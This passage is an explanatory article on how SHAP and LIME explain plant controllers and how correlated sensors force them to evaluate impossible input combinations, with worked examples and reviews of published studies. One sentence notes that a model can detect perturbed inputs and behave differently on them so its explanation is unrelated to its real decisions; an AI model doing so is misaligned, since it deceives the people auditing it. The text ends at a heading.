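# SHAP and LIME explanations of plant controllers with correlated sensors: the problem of impossible inputs

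## How do SHAP and LIME explain a controller's action?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are two methods for explaining a single output of a mathematical model. Each gives every input a number, called its attribution, that represents how the input contributed to the output. In their general form, both methods change the inputs, run the model again and record how the output changes, without using the model's internal workings. Machine-learning researchers developed them for models that classify text, images and tabular data, and engineers have since applied them to process plant controllers.

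A process plant, such as a refinery or a chemical reactor, has thermometers, pressure gauges, flow meters and analysers. A controller is any rule that turns their readings into an action, such as opening a valve or setting a coolant temperature. The simplest controllers are fixed formulas that use one reading to adjust one valve. A model predictive controller (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the plant to predict its behaviour, and solves an optimisation problem to choose the next action. Pathak, Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2024), in *Enhancing Human Operators Trust in MPC Controllers Through an Explainable AI Methodology*, give a small example of a controller for a stirred tank in which a chemical reaction releases heat. It reads the concentration and temperature of the feed and the concentration at the outlet, and sets the temperature of the coolant in the jacket around the tank.

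Other controllers are neural networks that engineers train by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The trained rule is called a "policy", which is akin to what a control engineer calls a controller (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021, *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*). Reinforcement learning is already used in working plants. Aramco and the control-equipment maker Yokogawa trained several such controllers on a simulator before using them on the acid gas removal unit of the Fadhili gas plant, with the safety interlocks still in force, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*. C&EN's *Japan’s Eneos uses AI to run plant* reports that Eneos Materials handed control of a distillation column to Yokogawa's software after a yearlong test.

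Operators have practical reasons to want explanations from such a system. Most of them learned on single loops, with one reading and one valve, while an MPC handles many readings and valves at once. Pathak and colleagues note that operators sometimes switch an MPC off when they cannot follow its predictions. Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026), in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, write that nonlinear dynamics, hard safety constraints and numerical optimisation make individual moves opaque. Some systems only recommend moves, which a person must accept or refuse. At the chemical company Evonik, operators review a model's recommendations before they adjust the plant (Chemical Processing, *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*). Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, describe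 a "trust gap" between the engineers who design an optimiser and the operators who must act on its recommendations. They study a grinding machine whose optimiser has 22 inputs. Developers want explanations too. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), a study of a compressed-air controller, recommends explanations of single decisions for debugging and checking edge cases.

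If the stirred tank's coolant is 3 degrees colder than usual, a SHAP explanation might attribute 2.5 of those degrees to the feed concentration, 0.5 to the outlet concentration, and none to the feed temperature.

### Sensors that move together

SHAP and LIME explanations treat sensor readings as separate items, but the readings in a plant are rarely separate. Sensors are coupled when their readings constrain one another, and this constraint can have several causes.

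Conservation of mass and energy is the most basic reason that plant sensors are correlated. When a tank with one inlet and one outlet holds a steady level, inflow equals outflow, so two correct flow meters on it show the same number. In a heat exchanger, the cold stream gains the heat that the hot stream loses, apart from losses to the air. Two flows and four temperatures describe the exchanger, and any five of them are enough to estimate the sixth.

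Feedback loops add couplings that physics alone would not impose. A level controller opens the outlet valve whenever the tank fills, so over time the recorded valve positions resemble the recorded levels. In the reactor of Pathak and colleagues, both a balance and a feedback loop linked the readings. When they ramped the feed concentration, the outlet concentration changed because more material was reacting, and the coolant temperature changed because the controller was compensating. The feed temperature, an independent disturbance, did not change. Two readings can also share an outside cause. For example, a hot afternoon warms both the cooling water and the air that a compressor draws in, though neither affects the other.

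Engineers also build in couplings between inputs. They often fit two or three thermometers at one critical point so that the plant still has a reading if one fails, and these duplicates differ only by noise and calibration error. They also feed controllers calculated signals, such as a heat duty derived from a flow and two temperatures that the controller already reads. The robot arm that Remman and colleagues studied has a similar overlap. Its controller reads both the joint angles and the distance from the gripper to a lever, which hold much the same information about where the arm is.

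Lagged copies are the last common source of correlated inputs. To detect whether a temperature is rising, a controller may take the readings from this minute, the last minute and the one before as three inputs. A large vessel cannot cool by forty degrees in a minute, so the three numbers stay close. Explanation software usually does not account for this. For example, the LIME package's version for networks that read time series puts the time steps in separate columns.

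These couplings differ in strength. A calculated signal always matches the result of its formula, but two readings linked by a feedback loop can diverge for a while after every disturbance.

### The Shapley formula

SHAP is based on a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its players. When SHAP explains a controller's action, the players are the sensor readings, and the earnings are the difference between the controller's current action and its average action.

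Let the controller have n inputs. A coalition S is a set of inputs that the calculation treats as known. The value function v(S) is the controller's average action when only the inputs in S are held at their actual values. (Reinforcement-learning texts use "value function" for a forecast of future reward; that quantity is called the return estimate here.) The attribution of input i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

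where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S.

The second bracket is the change in the average action when input i joins the inputs already known. That change depends on which inputs those are. For example, learning the feed concentration may change the average a lot if no other input is known, but only a little if the outlet concentration is known. Shapley's rule therefore averages the change over all the orders in which the inputs could become known, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S precede i. The stirred tank's three inputs can become known in six orders. The feed concentration comes first in two of them, second after the feed temperature in one, second after the outlet concentration in one, and last in two, so the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

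Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They justify the Shapley formula by proving that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only this formula has three properties. First, the attributions add up exactly to the difference between the present action and the average action. Second, an input that is absent from the explanation's starting point receives an attribution of zero. Third, if engineers change a controller so that an input contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, that input's attribution cannot fall.

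The proof takes the value function v as given, but v is hard to define for a neural network. A network with three inputs needs all three values to produce an output, so we can't find v for the feed concentration by giving the network that input alone. We could train a new network for each subset of inputs, as an older method does for linear regression, but n inputs would require up to 2ⁿ networks, and none of the new ones would be the controller that runs the plant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of feature attribution methods, calls the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in a Shapley explanation.

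### Running a controller with readings missing

Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the known inputs, which in principle means filling each gap with values that fit the known ones. Because this is hard to compute, they offer a simplification that assumes the inputs are independent and fills the gaps without using the known values. KernelSHAP, their general-purpose procedure, is normally run with this assumption, and the result is the marginal Shapley value, which some software calls "interventional". The conditional Shapley value, which uses the known values to fill the gaps, gives the same v in general only if the inputs are independent.

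To make a reading "missing", the SHAP software replaces it with the values that reading takes in the background data, a set of stored plant states. The documentation of ModelOriented's kernelshap package describes the same operation starting from the table of stored states. In every row, the software overwrites the columns of the known inputs with today's readings and leaves the other columns unchanged. It then runs the controller on each row and averages the actions to get v(S).

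In a simple example, a plant has two temperature readings, x1 and x2, that always rise and fall together. The background data contain two equally frequent states, (0,0) and (2,2), in degrees above a reference temperature. The plant is now at (2,2). Controller Q sets its action u to the mean of the readings, u = (x1 + x2)/2, so its current action is 2.

| Known readings | States on which Q runs | Q's actions | v |
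|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0) and (2,2) | 0 and 2 | 1 |
| x1 | (2,0) and (2,2) | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| x2 | (0,2) and (2,2) | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| both | (2,2) | 2 | 2 |

With two inputs there are two orders, each with weight 1/2. If x1 comes first, it raises the average action from 1 to 1.5; if it comes second, it raises it from 1.5 to 2. Its attribution is therefore ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5. The attribution for x2 is also 0.5, and the two add up to the difference between the average action, 1, and the present action, 2. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut for linear rules gives the same result by multiplying each input's coefficient by its distance from its average, here 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5.

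Two of the states in the table, (2,0) and (0,2), have never occurred in the plant. Each is an off-manifold state, a combination of readings that the plant does not produce in operation, although each reading alone may be ordinary. Here, readings of 0 and 2 are both ordinary, and neither would trigger a single-sensor alarm. KernelSHAP made (2,0) by writing today's x1 into a stored row from a cooler moment. This does no harm for Q, because its formula works as well at (2,0) as anywhere else. But a network trained on the plant's own records would have had only (0,0) and (2,2) as training inputs, so its training would not have determined its output at (2,0) or (0,2).

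With more than two inputs, the values that replace the missing readings in each row all come from the same stored moment, so they are consistent with one another. The mismatch is between these values and the known readings.

The full table doubles in size with each added input, so the grinding machine's 22 inputs would require 2²² rows, or about 4.2 million. KernelSHAP avoids computing most of them by using regression. It samples coalitions, writes each as a string of ones (known) and zeros (missing), computes v for each, and fits a linear formula that predicts v from the string. The fitted coefficients are the attributions. To reproduce Shapley's rule, the fit must give each coalition of size |S| the weight (n − 1) / [C(n,|S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)], where C(n,|S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Coalitions with almost all or almost no inputs known get the most weight. With 22 inputs,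 a coalition of one has a weight of 1/22 and a coalition of eleven has a weight of about one four-millionth. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the attributions to add up.

By default, the SHAP software samples 2n + 2,048 coalitions for n inputs, or 2,092 for 22 inputs. Each coalition requires one run of the controller per background row, so explaining one action with a hundred background rows takes about 209,000 runs. That is a lot of computation if every run is an optimisation. Since version 0.47.0, the software also keeps only ten inputs in the fit unless the user asks for more, so at least twelve of the 22 readings would get an attribution of zero.

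The background data also determine what the action is compared with. Pathak and colleagues used states from normal operation, so all attributions are zero when the reactor is at its usual steady state and become nonzero when something disturbs it. Remman and colleagues ran their trained controller for fifteen test episodes on the real robot and used the recorded data, excluding the episodes that contained the decisions they wanted to explain.

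DeepSHAP is a faster method for neural networks. It passes contributions backwards through the network layer by layer, using the network's internal weights, instead of running the whole network on thousands of altered states. It only approximates the Shapley values, and it still needs background data. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 samples for a good estimate of the averages and 1,000 for a very good one. DeepSHAP does not solve the problem of impossible inputs, because it estimates the same averages over background states and does not check whether the readings could occur together.

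### LIME on a table of readings

LIME calculates its numbers without game theory. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still look simple close to one input. Their method generates altered versions of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula, usually a linear one, to the results, giving more weight to versions near the original. They worked it out for texts and images, where altering the input means deleting words or greying out patches at random. The version for tables, which a plant engineer would use, comes from the software. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) described its default steps and analysed them mathematically in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*.

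First the software splits each sensor's recorded values into four bins at the quartiles and computes the mean and spread of each bin. Then it generates perturbed states, 5,000 by default. For each sensor in each state, it picks one of the four bins at random and draws a value from a bell curve with that bin's mean and spread, cut off at the bin's edges. It runs the controller on every perturbed state and records, for each sensor, a one if the value fell into the same bin as the actual reading and a zero if it did not.

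LIME then gives a perturbed state with k sensors outside their actual bins the weight exp(−k/2ν²), where ν is a width that the user can set. The LIME documentation gives the default as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Since each sensor leaves its bin three times out of four, a typical perturbed state has three quarters of its sensors displaced. At the default width, it still has about half the weight of a state with none displaced, so the "local" neighbourhood that LIME examines is broad. (Garreau and von Luxburg print a slightly larger width, √(0.75d) for d columns, which raises the figure to about 0.6.)

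Last, a weighted linear regression with a mild penalty on large coefficients (ridge regression) predicts the controller's action from the ones and zeros. Its coefficients are the explanation. For example, a line of the output could be "feed concentration above 10.6: −1.8". Because the regression uses only the bins, two plant states in the same bins get the same explanation apart from sampling noise, and a small drift across a bin edge can change the explanation abruptly. The software also returns a score for how well the linear formula fits the perturbed states, but a good score is no evidence that those states could occur.

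In this procedure, one sensor's value never affects the draw for another. The LIME documentation describes sampling each column separately, from its own mean and standard deviation. Garreau and von Luxburg state that two inputs may be highly correlated in the data and yet "there is no trace of it in the resulting sampling". LIME breaks these correlations more than KernelSHAP does. KernelSHAP takes its missing readings from one stored moment, while LIME draws every reading afresh, so even the readings of two duplicate thermometers can land in opposite quartiles.

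The two-temperature example shows how heavily LIME can rely on such states. With two bins per reading instead of four, one for 0 and one for 2, LIME draws (0,0), (0,2), (2,0) and (2,2) equally often. Controller Q is linear, so the fit is exact apart from the effect of a small penalty, and each reading gets a coefficient of 1. That is twice its Shapley attribution, because LIME compares a reading of 2 with a reading of 0, while SHAP compares it with the average reading, 1. Half the draws are off-manifold, and the distance weights reduce their influence only slightly. At the default width, the actual state (2,2) has weight 1, the impossible states (2,0) and (0,2) have weight 0.64 each, and (0,0), the only other state the plant visits, has weight 0.41.

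## How do impossible sensor combinations distort the explanation?

SHAP and LIME treat a controller's actions for impossible sensor combinations the same way as its actions for real ones. If the controller is a trained network, its actions for impossible combinations are largely arbitrary.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce an error, or raise a reward, averaged over the states in the training data. A combination of readings that never occurs adds nothing to that average, so the network's output there doesn't affect its score. Many networks can therefore score equally well and give nearly the same actions in states the plant reaches, yet respond differently to impossible combinations. Each network's response to those combinations depends on its architecture, its random starting weights and when training stopped. Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Its trial-and-error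 phase drives the plant into unusual states, but only by varying the actions, so the readings still obey the plant's physics.

A network's output usually changes smoothly, so close to a real state it can't differ much from the output at that state. Farther away, it can differ more. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, trained 100 small networks on data with two inputs that had a correlation of 0.9 and a target that depended only on the first. The outputs varied much more from one network to the next as the inputs moved away from the data.

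### Three controllers that run the plant identically

Two other controllers, R and S, could also run the two-temperature plant. Controller R computes a weighted difference of the readings: u = 3x1 − 2x2. Controller S adds a term to Q: u = (x1 + x2)/2 + 10·max(0, x1 − x2 − 1). The extra term is zero unless x1 is more than one degree above x2, which never happens in this plant.

| State | Occurs in the plant | Q | R | S |
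|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2,2) | yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (2,0) | no | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| (0,2) | no | 1 | −4 | 1 |

The three controllers have different marginal Shapley values, even though nobody could tell them apart from the plant's operating records. When only x1 is known, KernelSHAP runs S on (2,0) and (2,2) and averages the actions, 11 and 2, to get v = 6.5. When only x2 is known, it runs S on (0,2) and (2,2) and gets v = 1.5, the same as for Q.

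| | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v(x1) | 1.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| v(x2) | 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
| v(both) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attribution of x1 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Attribution of x2 | 0.5 | −2 | −2 |

For S, the attribution of x1 is ½ × (6.5 − 1) + ½ × (2 − 1.5) = 3, and that of x2 is ½ × (1.5 − 1) + ½ × (2 − 6.5) = −2. The −2 comes entirely from the single output of 11 at (2,0). An operator who reads it will conclude that the second thermometer is lowering the action, but if that thermometer drifts up by half a degree while the plant is at (2,2), S raises its action by 0.25, the same as Q does.

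R gets the same two attributions, and it does subtract one sensor reading from the other. The same half-degree drift makes R lower its action by 1. So an engineer who sees 3 and −2 can't tell whether the controller subtracts the readings, which would make it very sensitive to calibration error, or averages them and has an odd output for a combination of readings that never occurs in the plant.

In the example, adding any amount d to a controller's output at the off-manifold point (2,0) raises v(x1) by d/2, which raises the attribution of x1 by d/4 and lowers that of x2 by d/4. An amount added at (0,2) does the reverse, and the two effects cancel only if the amounts are equal. S has d = 10, so Q's attributions of 0.5 and 0.5 shift by 2.5 in opposite directions. With a suitable output at (2,0), any pair of numbers that add up to 1 can be the explanation of a controller that behaves exactly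 like Q in the plant. Checking the sum does not reveal the distortion, because Shapley attributions add up correctly whatever the controller does at the impossible states.

By the same rule, chance differences in training can change the attributions considerably. Suppose an engineer trains the controller several times, and its outputs at the two impossible states vary independently between runs with a standard deviation of 4. Each attribution then varies with a standard deviation of about 1.4, nearly three times the 0.5 that Q gives each reading, even though all the trained versions would run the plant equally well. Someone could also exploit the model's freedom at impossible inputs deliberately. Because perturbed inputs are recognisable, a model can treat them differently from real ones, so that its explanation is unrelated to its real decisions. Sarpong and Commey cite manipulations that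 changed explanations arbitrarily with almost no change in predictions.

The values 3 and −2 correctly describe the formula for S, which would output 11 if someone fed it (2,0). Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, writes that the choice between marginal and conditional values is not settled, because it is legitimate to ask what happens to the output when someone sets the inputs by hand, and marginal values show this. Some engineers may want to know that, for instance to learn how the controller would respond to a failed sensor. The values mislead when an operator takes them as the reason for an action in normal running, which is how most people would read an explanation. Gnasso also notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP variant for decision trees, use the marginal version by default, so users can get it without choosing it.

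### LIME on the same controller

LIME's perturbed states include the same impossible combination of readings. With the two bins per reading used earlier, S's actions on the four states are 0, 1, 11 and 2. LIME fits one slope to each reading.

Each slope is a weighted average of two differences. Moving x1 into its actual bin changes the action from 1 to 2 if x2 is in its actual bin, and from 0 to 11 if x2 is in the wrong bin. At the default kernel width, the distance weights make the first difference count for 61% of the average and the second for 39%, so the slope for x1 is 0.61 × 1 + 0.39 × 11, or about 4.9. The slope for x2 is 0.61 × (2 − 11) + 0.39 × (1 − 0), or about −5.1. Both of Q's slopes were 1.

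A smaller kernel width, which should make the explanation more local, makes the slope for x2 worse:

| Kernel width | Slope of x1 for S | Slope of x2 for S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | −7.8 |
| 1.06 (default for two inputs) | 4.9 | −5.1 |
| very large | 6 | −4 |

LIME's distance counts the readings outside their actual bins, so the nearest neighbours of (2,2) are (2,0) and (0,2), which are both impossible. The farthest is (0,0), the only other state the plant visits, so narrowing the kernel removes it first. Apart from the effect of the ridge penalty, the two slopes for S differ by 10 at every width, so no width brings both back to 1. If the width is so small that only (2,2) keeps any weight, the penalty pulls both slopes to zero.

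At a very large width, LIME gives S slopes of 6 and −4, the same slopes it gives R at any width, so it can fail to distinguish the same two controllers that SHAP does. At the default width, LIME's score for the quality of the fit is 1 for Q and R, whose formulas are linear, and about 0.68 for S. An engineer who checks the score would learn that S is not linear over the perturbed states, but not that the bend lies in states the plant never reaches.

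In the master's thesis *Model-Agnostic Machine Learning Explainability for Regression Tasks in Physical Systems*, Grosche (2021) varied LIME's kernel width for a simulated oscillator with friction and a periodic driving force. The attributions for the starting velocity changed drastically with the width. Grosche notes that choosing the width properly requires an expert who already knows the right attributions, which removes much of the reason for using LIME.

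LIME's default neighbourhood for tabular data is far too broad to avoid extrapolation. The first version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) is more favourable to LIME. It groups LIME with methods that use a model's slope close to real data and states that these "do not suffer from extrapolation". That claim would be fair for a method that moved each reading by a hundredth of a degree.

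### Simulations with shuffled inputs

The two-temperature example uses a term chosen to cause distortion. Hooker and colleagues asked whether ordinary training produces the same kind of distortion. They studied permutation importance, an older method that scores an input over a whole dataset. It shuffles the input's column, so each row gets a value from another row, and measures how much the model's prediction error grows. Like KernelSHAP, it combines values from different moments. To score the importance of pregnancy in a model that also reads gender, the method would test pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

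Their main simulation had ten inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The output was a weighted sum of the inputs plus a little noise. The first five inputs had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5, so the researchers knew the correct ranking in advance. All inputs were independent except the first two, whose correlation the researchers could set. They used 2,000 observations at a time to train random forests (averages of many decision trees), networks with one hidden layer of 20 units, and linear regressions.

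When all ten inputs were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly, including the ties. When the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked those two above the three other inputs with the same weight, and often above the input with a weight of 1.2. The linear regressions kept the correct order. The weighted sum was the same in both tests, so the correlation accounts for the new ranking.

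Suppose that two inputs to a forest rise and fall together, and that the method needs a prediction where the first is high and the second is low, far from any training data. Each tree predicts an average from training data where both inputs are high or both are low, depending on which input it split on. The resulting prediction may be far from the original even if the shuffled input has no effect on the target. Hooker and colleagues confirmed this with a target that depended only on the first input. The forests recovered that relationship fairly well inside the range of the data, but outside it their predictions also changed with the second input. In networks, the distortion comes from the growing disagreement described above.

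More data removed the overrating only when correlations were low. In a variant where the first two inputs had weights of 0.8, the researchers tried correlations from 0 to 0.9 and datasets of 100 to 5,000 observations. At high correlations, larger datasets reduced the overrating, but it remained even with 5,000 observations. Plants produce millions of readings, but a longer record of normal operation adds more points along the same narrow band and few or none in the empty corners.

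Hooker and colleagues measured how well a trained model's importance scores recover those of the process behind the data. They distinguish this from a "model audit", which describes whatever one fixed model does. An explanation of a controller is closer to an audit, so these results do not measure the error in it. One finding still applies to controllers, which is that ordinary training, even on a target as simple as a weighted sum, leaves outputs in the empty regions wrong enough to change the inputs' importance ranking.

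The method also differs from SHAP, although Hooker and colleagues remark that some implementations of Shapley values share its structure. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that SHAP fills in missing inputs by the same kind of substitution, so it is open to the same extrapolation. They knew of no systematic measurement of how strong the effect is in SHAP before their own experiments, which reuse the ten-input test.

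Grosche's thesis includes a small example with SHAP itself. In one test, the models' inputs were an oscillator's starting position and velocity, the time, and the starting energy, which is calculated from the position and velocity. The exact simulator doesn't use the energy input, and SHAP correctly gave it no credit. For a deep network trained on the simulator's data, however, SHAP gave the energy substantial credit when it was high, where there were few data points. Grosche suggests that the network was using the energy to predict when the oscillator would cross from one resting position to the other. That may be true, but to test the energy's contribution, SHAP had to combine energies with positions and velocities that couldn't produce them. The network's training data contained no such combinations, so the credit could equally be an artefact, and the attributions alone can't show which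 explanation is right. This is the same choice as the one between R and S, but here the network wasn't designed to create the problem.

LIME assigned importance to the energy even for the simulator, which does not use it. Grosche attributes this to LIME changing several inputs at once. Sampling noise probably also contributed, because the thesis used 500 perturbed states per explanation, a tenth of the software's default, and LIME also assigned importance to a purely random input.

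### When the distortion is small and when it grows

If a controller is additive, meaning that its action is a sum of separate functions of each reading, impossible combinations do not distort the attributions. For u = g₁(x1) + g₂(x2) + …, the marginal attribution of reading i is gᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of gᵢ over the background data, which does not depend on how the readings are combined. Hooker and colleagues prove the equivalent result for permutation importance in linear regressions, where an input's expected score depends on its coefficient and spread but not on its correlation with other inputs. This is why their linear models ranked the inputs in the correct order.

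Additivity does not make the attributions unique, though. Q and R are both additive and agree at every state of the plant, so training on the plant's records could produce either. In a linear regression with two inputs, the variance of each fitted coefficient is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. Compared with independent inputs, the variance is about 5 times as large at a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 times as large at 0.99. If the readings match perfectly, the data determine only the sum of the two coefficients. Many training methods add a penalty on large weights, which would favour Q over R, but that preference comes from the training method and is not evidence about the plant.

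The more strongly two sensors are correlated, the more of the substituted states are unrealistic for the plant. Borgonovo and colleagues plot two inputs with a correlation of 0.95 before and after shuffling, and many of the shuffled points land far outside the original band. If both inputs follow a bell curve, the share of unrealistic pairs is easy to calculate. We can count a pair as unrealistic if its two readings differ by more than three times the standard deviation of the difference in real data, which only 0.3% of real pairs do.

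| Correlation between two readings | Foreign pairs after shuffling |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 76% |

At a correlation of 0.5, almost every substituted pair might have occurred during the controller's training. Duplicate thermometers on a vessel whose temperature varies widely are in the bottom row or beyond it, as are successive readings of a temperature that changes slowly.

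For strongly coupled sensors, the distortion depends on how the controller combines their readings. A controller has an interaction when the effect of one reading depends on the value of another, as in S, where x1 has a much larger effect once it is well above x2. Learned networks contain many interactions because each hidden unit combines many inputs before applying a nonlinear function. The data determine the shape of an interaction only for combinations of readings that occur.

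Limits on the action create interactions even in a simple formula. Suppose the valve behind controller R can only deliver actions between 0 and 3. Normal operation only requires actions between 0 and 2, so the limits never change them. But at the impossible states (2,0) and (0,2), the limits change the action from 6 to 3 and from −4 to 0, respectively. The attributions for an ordinary action of 2 therefore change from 3 and −2 to 1.25 and −0.25, although the limits don't affect that action.

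Switching logic, which is common in plants, can have larger effects because a switch can change the action by any amount over a small change in the readings. For example, a controller may open a cooling valve fully when two thermometers disagree by more than a set margin, assuming one has failed. Replacing one thermometer's reading with one from a cooler moment trips this rule, so the attribution mixes the controller's ordinary response with its emergency response, although no emergency occurred. An MPC's output at an impossible state follows from its equations rather than from an accident of training, but contradictory readings can also push its optimiser against constraints that are inactive in normal running.

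The number of coupled inputs also matters. With two matched thermometers that read either 0 or 2, two of the four combinations are impossible. With ten, 1,022 of the 1,024 combinations are impossible, and training determines the network's output only for the other two. 99.8% of LIME's perturbed states would then be off the manifold. KernelSHAP does better because half its background rows match the state being explained and leave it unchanged, but it gives its largest finite weights to coalitions with one input known or one input missing. For those coalitions, the other half of the rows produce states in which one thermometer contradicts the other nine.

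Real datasets rarely allow such a clear count, because nobody knows the correct ranking. In the first version of their paper, Hooker and colleagues compared two importance scores for a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it and reused the old forest, and low when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. The difference may arise because the old forest had to extrapolate. It may also arise because a new forest can recover much of the lost information from inputs correlated with temperature, which would lower temperature's importance even if the old forest made sensible predictions for every combination of inputs.

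## How have explanations of plant controllers been computed in practice?

Most researchers who explain learned controllers with SHAP use its standard forms without adjusting for coupled inputs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024, of which 54 explain an action by scoring the controller's inputs. In 32 of the 54, the scores form a heat map, usually over an image such as a video game screen. For controllers that read tables of numbers, SHAP is the most common method, used in 13 papers compared with three for LIME. Of those 13, five use KernelSHAP, five use DeepSHAP and three use something else. In Saulières's summaries, only the robot-lever study by Remman and colleagues uses a variant that accounts for dependencies between inputs.

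Few of these papers test their explanations. Of the 238 papers that Saulières counts as clearly belonging to the field, 55 compare their explanations with those of another method and 55 include a user study. The applications include traffic lights, cranes and power grids. The closest to a process plant is probably a LIME study of heating and air conditioning.

Three studies of process equipment show in more detail how engineers compute these explanations. Pathak and colleagues explained the stirred tank's MPC. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues explained a compressed-air controller in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) explained a controller for four water tanks and used a language model to put the results into words.

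| | Stirred tank | Compressed air | Four water tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Linear MPC, imitated by a neural network | Neural network trained by reinforcement learning | Neural network trained by reinforcement learning |
| Inputs | Feed concentration, feed temperature, outlet concentration | Air pressure, demand forecasts, compressor levels | Four water levels, two tracking errors |
| Main couplings | Feed and outlet concentration | Pressure, demand and compressor levels; successive forecasts | Each controlled level and its error; upper and lower tanks |
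| Method | KernelSHAP | SHAP (variant not stated) and gradients | DeepSHAP |
| Background data | Normal steady operation | 1,024 randomly sampled states | Not stated |
| Reported check for impossible states | None | None | None |

### A neural network in place of the controller

Pathak and colleagues explained a surrogate, a model that stands in for the controller, rather than running KernelSHAP on the MPC itself. They simulated the MPC through many changes in the feed, recorded its moves, and trained a neural network, a random forest and a set of boosted decision trees to imitate it. They then used the neural network as the surrogate to explain.

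Pathak and colleagues tested a single disturbance, in which the feed concentration started to rise at t = 3 and levelled off at t = 4.2. The feed temperature's attribution was zero throughout, and the other two attributions were zero before the ramp. During the ramp, the feed concentration received a large negative attribution and the outlet concentration a smaller one. The feed concentration's attribution stayed constant from t = 4.2, and the outlet concentration's had returned to zero by t = 10. Pathak and colleagues read this as a sensible account of events, in which the richer feed drove the change, the outlet was disturbed for a while, and the coolant had to stay colder for as long as the feed stayed rich.

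The reactor parameters they publish are enough to calculate how much colder the coolant must be. If the feed concentration ramps from 10 to 11 kmol/m³, with the feed at 300 K and the outlet held at 2 kmol/m³, all within the ranges they plot, the mass and heat balances require a coolant temperature of about 299 K before the ramp and 271 K after it. Since attributions add up to the difference from the usual action, the feed concentration must end with an attribution of about −28 K.

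Much of the pattern would have appeared whatever the network had learned. The feed temperature never left its background value, so KernelSHAP replaced it with the same number, the action could not change, and its attribution was zero. Pathak and colleagues took the zero to mean that the feed temperature had no impact on the coolant. But by the same heat balance, a feed 10 K warmer would need coolant about 33 K colder, so a good controller must respond strongly to feed temperature. The zero only means that the feed temperature was normal. The same is true of the zeros before t = 3 and of the outlet concentration's zero after t = 10. Only the split between feed and outlet concentration, from t = 3 to t = 10, depended on how the network responds to new combinations of readings.

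Even there, the distortion was probably small. Near the end of the ramp, KernelSHAP has to evaluate two mixed states. One combines the high feed concentration with a normal outlet, which the plant reaches once it has settled. The other combines a normal feed with a disturbed outlet, which could happen just after the feed returns to normal. With only three inputs, two of them coupled, a simulation with many disturbances may well have included both states. Pathak and colleagues do not report whether theirs did. They name controllers with more variables as future work, and mixed states would be harder to cover there.

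The surrogate network adds another risk because it was trained only on the MPC's moves in the simulated states, whereas the MPC's equations determine its response even to impossible readings. Pathak and colleagues confirmed on a separate dataset that their models imitate the MPC well, but that test doesn't measure how well they imitate it in mixed states unless the dataset contains some.

In the two-temperature plant, suppose the real controller is Q and an engineer trains a surrogate on its records. The surrogate could be R or S, since both match Q in every recorded state. If it is S, KernelSHAP would give attributions of 3 and −2 instead of Q's 0.5 and 0.5. Those numbers describe the formula of S, so they would describe the controller only if S ran the plant.

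An engineer could test for this error directly by running the real MPC on the mixed states and comparing its actions with the surrogate's. Three inputs have eight coalitions, so a hundred background rows would need at most 800 optimisations. However, an MPC usually also relies on its previous move and on an internal estimate of the plant's condition, and the engineer would have to choose these for each mixed state. The surrogate's three inputs omit both, so it may not match the MPC exactly even in ordinary operation. An easier test would compare the three surrogates that Pathak and colleagues had already trained. Decision trees give a flat response outside their training data, while networks usually continue a slope, so similar attributions from all three would suggest that the attributions depend little on extrapolation. The published attributions are for the network only.

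TabularSHAP, described by Saulières, has the same weakness. It fits decision trees to a controller's recorded decisions and then explains the trees. Bezold and colleagues warn that surrogates such as decision trees and rule tables may be reliable only where training data are dense, but SHAP's substitutions often fall outside those regions.

Pathak and colleagues conclude only that the approach "has the potential to enhance operators' understanding". They base this on one ramp and one controlled variable, and they report no trial with operators.

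### Compressors and randomly sampled states

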